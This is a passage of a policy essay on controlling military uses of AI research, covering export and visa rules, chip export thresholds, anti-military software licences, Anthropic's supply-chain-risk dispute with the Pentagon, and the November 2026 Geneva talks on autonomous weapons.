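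A laboratory loses the exemption from export rules when it accepts limits on publication. J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on an air force project to steer drones with electrically charged gas instead of moving flaps. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to the data. In 2008 a jury convicted him of breaking arms export rules, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison.

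NSDD-189 therefore deliberately leaves a gap in the government's control over research. Any army may read a published method for tracking vehicles, and the government can prevent this only if it recognises the military value before publication and has the power to classify the work. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling the weights of the most advanced AI models, but it exempted models whose weights were already public. The next administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule.

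Some leading AI researchers want more secrecy, including security clearances for certain topics. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) reply that nobody has defined those topics clearly, and that the code and expertise needed for autonomous weapons have already spread around the world. Their reply is convincing for object detection and navigation, but less so for a method that only one laboratory has, because secrecy could delay its use elsewhere. The delay would be shorter if more groups were close to the same result, as is also true when a group withdraws from research.

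### Research security and visas

Governments have increasingly tried to control researchers instead of what they publish. Under a presidential memorandum of January 2021, American universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must run research-security programmes, which cover foreign travel, computer security and export rules. A 2022 law bars researchers from federal grants if they belong to certain recruitment schemes run by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Since 2023 the Pentagon has also checked the foreign ties of applicants for fundamental research grants and can reject them over those ties, although researchers may publish the work freely.

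Visa rules apply earlier, before researchers enter the country. A proclamation that President Trump signed in May 2020, and President Biden kept, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support military-civil fusion. CSET estimated that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, promised to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively", but that August Trump said the United States would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Britain requires many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects to obtain a security certificate before they apply for a visa, and in 2020 it extended the requirement to advanced conventional weapons technology.

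Consular officers and university administrators enforce most of these rules, and they usually know little about the research. They cannot tell from where an applicant studied what the applicant will work on in ten years, since a student from one of China's defence universities may want to build missiles or to leave China for good.

There is a reasonable case for such checks. Someone who spends five years in a laboratory learns things that aren't in any paper, such as which approaches failed and how to make an unreliable system work. Refusing a place to a foreign army officer keeps this experience from that army and does little harm to science.

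The harm grows when the rules cover thousands of students. In surveys during the 2010s, more than 80 per cent of Chinese citizens with American science doctorates were still in the United States five years after earning them. Turning such people away mostly deprives American laboratories of researchers, some of whom will work in China instead. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, after the Justice Department had spent several years prosecuting academics over their links with China. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group distributed the survey, so worried scientists were probably more likely to answer, but Xie and colleagues also found that departures had risen.

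### The expulsion of Qian Xuesen

Simmons-Edler and colleagues use the Chinese rocket scientist Qian Xuesen as their historical example of a restriction that backfired. Qian came to the United States in 1935, studied at MIT and Caltech, and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He advised the American military during the Second World War, and in 1945 he went to Germany to question captured rocket engineers.

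In 1950 the government accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party and took away his security clearance. He could no longer do much of his work and decided to go back to China. Officials then seized his luggage, which was full of technical papers, and detained him for two weeks. They ordered his deportation but kept him in the country for five more years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He finally left in September 1955, as China was releasing captured American airmen.

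Within months Qian was helping to plan China's missile programme, which he led for many years. In 1966 China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead, and in 1970 it put its first satellite into orbit. Dan Kimball, a former US secretary of the navy, called Qian's expulsion "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that Qian built China's missile programme under coercion. That is doubtful, since he had tried to leave the United States in 1950 and joined the Chinese Communist Party within a few years of his return. It is also hard to know how much he sped the programme up. The Soviet Union gave China missiles and sent engineers to help copy them, so China would have had some missiles without him.

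His case is a strong warning against expelling an expert who already has the knowledge, but it is less relevant to refusing a visa to a 22-year-old who has yet to acquire it. It is also famous because it went so badly, whereas a refusal that slowed a foreign weapons programme would probably never become public.

### Chips and the export threshold

Exports of chips are easier to control than the spread of ideas. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China.

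Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that these controls have almost no effect on autonomous weapons, because a drone doesn't need a powerful chip. Their example is Shield AI's V-Bat drone. The company says its autonomy software needs a computer that can perform 100 trillion operations a second. That is the speed of Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, which is from the same family of modules that investigators found in Russian drones. The researchers compare this with an export threshold of 4,800 trillion operations a second, 48 times as high.

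That comparison mixes two units. The 4,800 limit, set by the Federal Register rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is measured in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's figure of 100 trillion is for 8-bit numbers, so the module scores 100 × 8 = 800, and the limit is only six times as high.

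Nvidia's figure also includes a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS excludes such shortcuts. Without the shortcut, the module performs about 50 trillion operations a second and scores 400, a twelfth of the threshold.

BIS relaxed the controls in January 2026. It had presumed it would refuse licences to sell chips above the 4,800 threshold to China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second (BIS, 2026). Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, qualifies for this review. The 4,800 threshold still determines which chips need a licence.

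| How one counts the module | Its score | 4,800 threshold | 21,000 limit of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advertised figure | 800 | 6 times as high | 26 times as high |
| Without the shortcut | 400 | 12 times as high | 53 times as high |

The factor of 48 was therefore wrong, but the conclusion holds. BIS also has a stricter test for chips with high performance for their area, but that test starts at 1,600, still twice the module's higher score. A limit low enough to cover the module would also cover many graphics cards for video games.

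The new rule requires each chip type to pass independent testing in the United States. A separate announcement by BIS (2026) adds that the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's note, says that the easier treatment applies only to direct exports from the United States. If a distributor in Singapore wants to resell the same chips to China, BIS still applies a presumption of refusal. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

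Small modules are still subject to some controls, which depend more on the buyer than on the chip's power. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a table by another law firm, lists a separate entry for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations a second. The Jetson is well above that. Chips under this entry need no licence for most civilian buyers in China, but they need one for Russia and for the Chinese military.

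Buyers can hide who they are. For example, a reseller can buy a few hundred computer modules for warehouse robots, sell them to a trading company in another country, and lose track of them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has only about a dozen officers abroad to check on such sales. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 carried Jetson computers despite a ban on selling them to Russia.

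China may not need to smuggle chips such as the Jetson Orin NX for long. Samsung makes that chip with a manufacturing process from 2018, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC already advertises a more advanced process. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expected a Chinese equivalent soon.

A drone's object detector is small enough to train on a few ordinary graphics cards, so the controls may have more effect on other military uses of AI. An army needs many data-centre chips to train a large language model to advise commanders, or to run millions of simulated battles. BIS began to treat those chips more leniently in 2026.

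### Licences that forbid military use

A university that publishes software can attach a licence forbidding military use. The university enforces the licence itself, by suing anyone who breaks the terms. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case about model railway software, a US federal appeals court held that ignoring the conditions of a free licence can infringe copyright.

A university can sue an army for breaching a software licence only if it discovers the breach. Weapons software is usually secret, and downloading a detector does not reveal what the engineer will use it for. The university then needs a court with jurisdiction over the user, so in practice it could not sue the Russian defence ministry. If the software is a trained model, it is also unclear whether copyright protects the weights, since a computer, not a person, produced them.

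Under US federal law, a copyright owner can sue the government for money but cannot obtain a court order to stop it from using the work. The German company Bitmanagement sued after the US Navy copied its 3D graphics software onto hundreds of thousands of computers. The company won $154,400.

Suppliers can also loosen their restrictions on military use. In November 2024, days after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used Llama, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use it. DeepSeek's original licence for its V3 model prohibited military use "in any way", but the company released its next well-known model, R1, under a licence that allows any use. Chinese military buyers have asked for tools built on DeepSeek's models.

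Licences that ban military use probably influence companies that employ lawyers. An American or European arms manufacturer will often avoid code licensed this way, because a customer or rival might find out about a breach. A Russian drone workshop doesn't have that worry. A ban may therefore restrain the armies a researcher distrusts least. A researcher who only wants to withhold consent can still use such a licence, but it is a poor way to slow an arms race.

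A company that keeps its model on its own computers has more control, because it can watch for forbidden uses and close a customer's account. Few universities offer software this way, so the best evidence of how a state responds to such control comes from a company.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later sought assurances that the armed forces would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Congress created such designations mainly to keep out suppliers that an enemy might use to spy on or sabotage military systems.

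On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

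The government's argument poses a problem for anyone who hopes to control military use through a supplier. A supplier can enforce a limit only if it keeps some power over the product after delivery, and the appeals court accepted that this power can make the supplier a risk. A university that releases a model's weights and keeps no power over them avoids that objection but cannot enforce any limits on their use.

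The Pentagon has a real interest here, because no army wants a supplier to be able to change or switch off its equipment during a battle. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his company's Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Ukraine depended on the service and had no good alternative.

But the government could have protected itself by buying from someone else. A designation goes further, since it can also keep a company's products out of other contractors' work for the Pentagon. A university that tried to impose similar limits would have reason to worry, because American universities receive so much research money from the Pentagon.

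The dispute shows that a government can penalise a supplier for setting limits, which may discourage others from setting their own. It does not show that Anthropic's limits kept AI out of any weapon. The Pentagon had three other suppliers under similar contracts, and small drones do not need a large language model to recognise a vehicle.

### Rules for the weapon itself

Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) propose regulating what armies build with AI, but not basic AI research. The regulation would include protecting the military images used to train models, and the models themselves.

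Armies already have a reason to restrict access to their training data, because they do not want an enemy to know what their weapons recognise. Such restrictions may prevent some transfers to allies or armed groups, but they do not stop an army from collecting its own images. By late 2024 OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, had gathered two million hours of video from drone crews, according to Reuters. Some useful data is public, such as xView, a set of satellite images with about a million labelled objects that two American defence agencies released in 2018 to encourage research. Developers can also train a model on simulated scenes.

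The same paper proposes that armies should not send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence alongside them. This would preserve some of the risk to soldiers' lives that makes governments hesitate to start wars. The rule is also practical, since outsiders can see whether soldiers are on a battlefield more easily than they can inspect software. But armies would have to put people in danger when they could send only machines. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones, most of them under remote control, largely because it was short of soldiers.

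Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) offer a two-part test to decide which military systems need extra oversight. A system must meet both parts:

1. It cannot work without AI methods such as neural networks, and these bring risks of their own, such as misidentifying targets or failing in unfamiliar places.
2. At least one of its AI functions helps to select targets, apply force or advise on the use of lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it.

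The table applies the test to systems and software of the kinds described earlier.

| System | Needs AI to work? | Helps decide on lethal force? | Extra oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, which compares radar signals with a fixed list | No | Yes | No |
| Attack drone that recognises fuel tanks with a neural network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model that recommends weapons to a commander | Yes | Yes, by advising | Yes |
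| Software that finds lost hikers in thermal images | Yes | No | No |

The test differs from the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system. It leaves out the Harpy, which selects its own targets, because the researchers consider such older weapons predictable and think existing rules cover them. It includes the language model, even though a commander makes the final decision, because people under time pressure often accept a machine's bad advice.

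A great advantage of the test for universities is that it does not depend on where a method came from. The hikers' software is not subject to oversight until someone makes it part of a weapon, and a civil clause cannot control that step.

The test only determines which systems deserve scrutiny. The five researchers want a voluntary group of states to agree on standards for testing those systems, including for how well a weapon performs in places unlike those where it was trained. They would ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions or commanding human soldiers, but they do not want a fixed rule on human control for every other weapon. In 2024, three of them had described a full ban on weapons that kill without direct human involvement as their ideal, so the later proposal is more modest.

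Each government's own staff would test its weapons. This protects secrets, but a government afraid of falling behind could pass a weapon that ought to fail. Existing national rules have the same weakness. The researchers complain that the Pentagon's directive, which requires new tests after a substantial change to a weapon's software, doesn't define "substantial". Britain's 2024 guidance includes outside audits and bans on some uses, but is not binding.

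They also want states to clarify when civilian AI becomes a lawful military target. Under the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol, an army may attack an object that contributes effectively to military action if destroying it brings a definite military advantage. A university data centre that runs targeting software could meet that description. The researchers add that scientists might become targets too, which seems exaggerated. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does not normally count weapons research as direct participation.

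### The Geneva talks of November 2026

An international treaty could bind several rivals at once, so that none had to hold back alone. The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a week in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the talks ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November.

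Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They argued that the existing laws of war did not anticipate machines choosing targets. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a tally by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, suggests wide agreement. Jurist, however, describes the same 98 states as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

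The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Foulkes (2026) reported in *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* that Israel also resisted binding controls. China's long-standing position is harder to classify. In 2018 it supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition included only weapons that were impossible to stop and able to learn beyond human expectations, which covers hardly any weapon an army would want.

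The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. The states agreed to let their group of experts draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a set of voluntary rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this "watered-down agreement" to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

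Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately, and campaigners complained of another delay. The experts now have a mandate to write rules instead of just discussing them, but the states that blocked a treaty this year can block it again in 2028.

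Even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that joined it, and they would need some way to check on one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging precedent for leaving research open, because it prohibits chemicals according to their intended purpose and so lets chemists study toxic substances for medicine or protection. However, its inspectors can visit factories and measure chemical stocks, and nobody can measure an army's targeting software in the same way.

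Supporters of a ban could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention. Canada and other states did this for anti-personnel mines after talks under the same consensus rule produced only weak limits in 1996. They agreed on one within about a year, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack and wanted to be able to use mines again.
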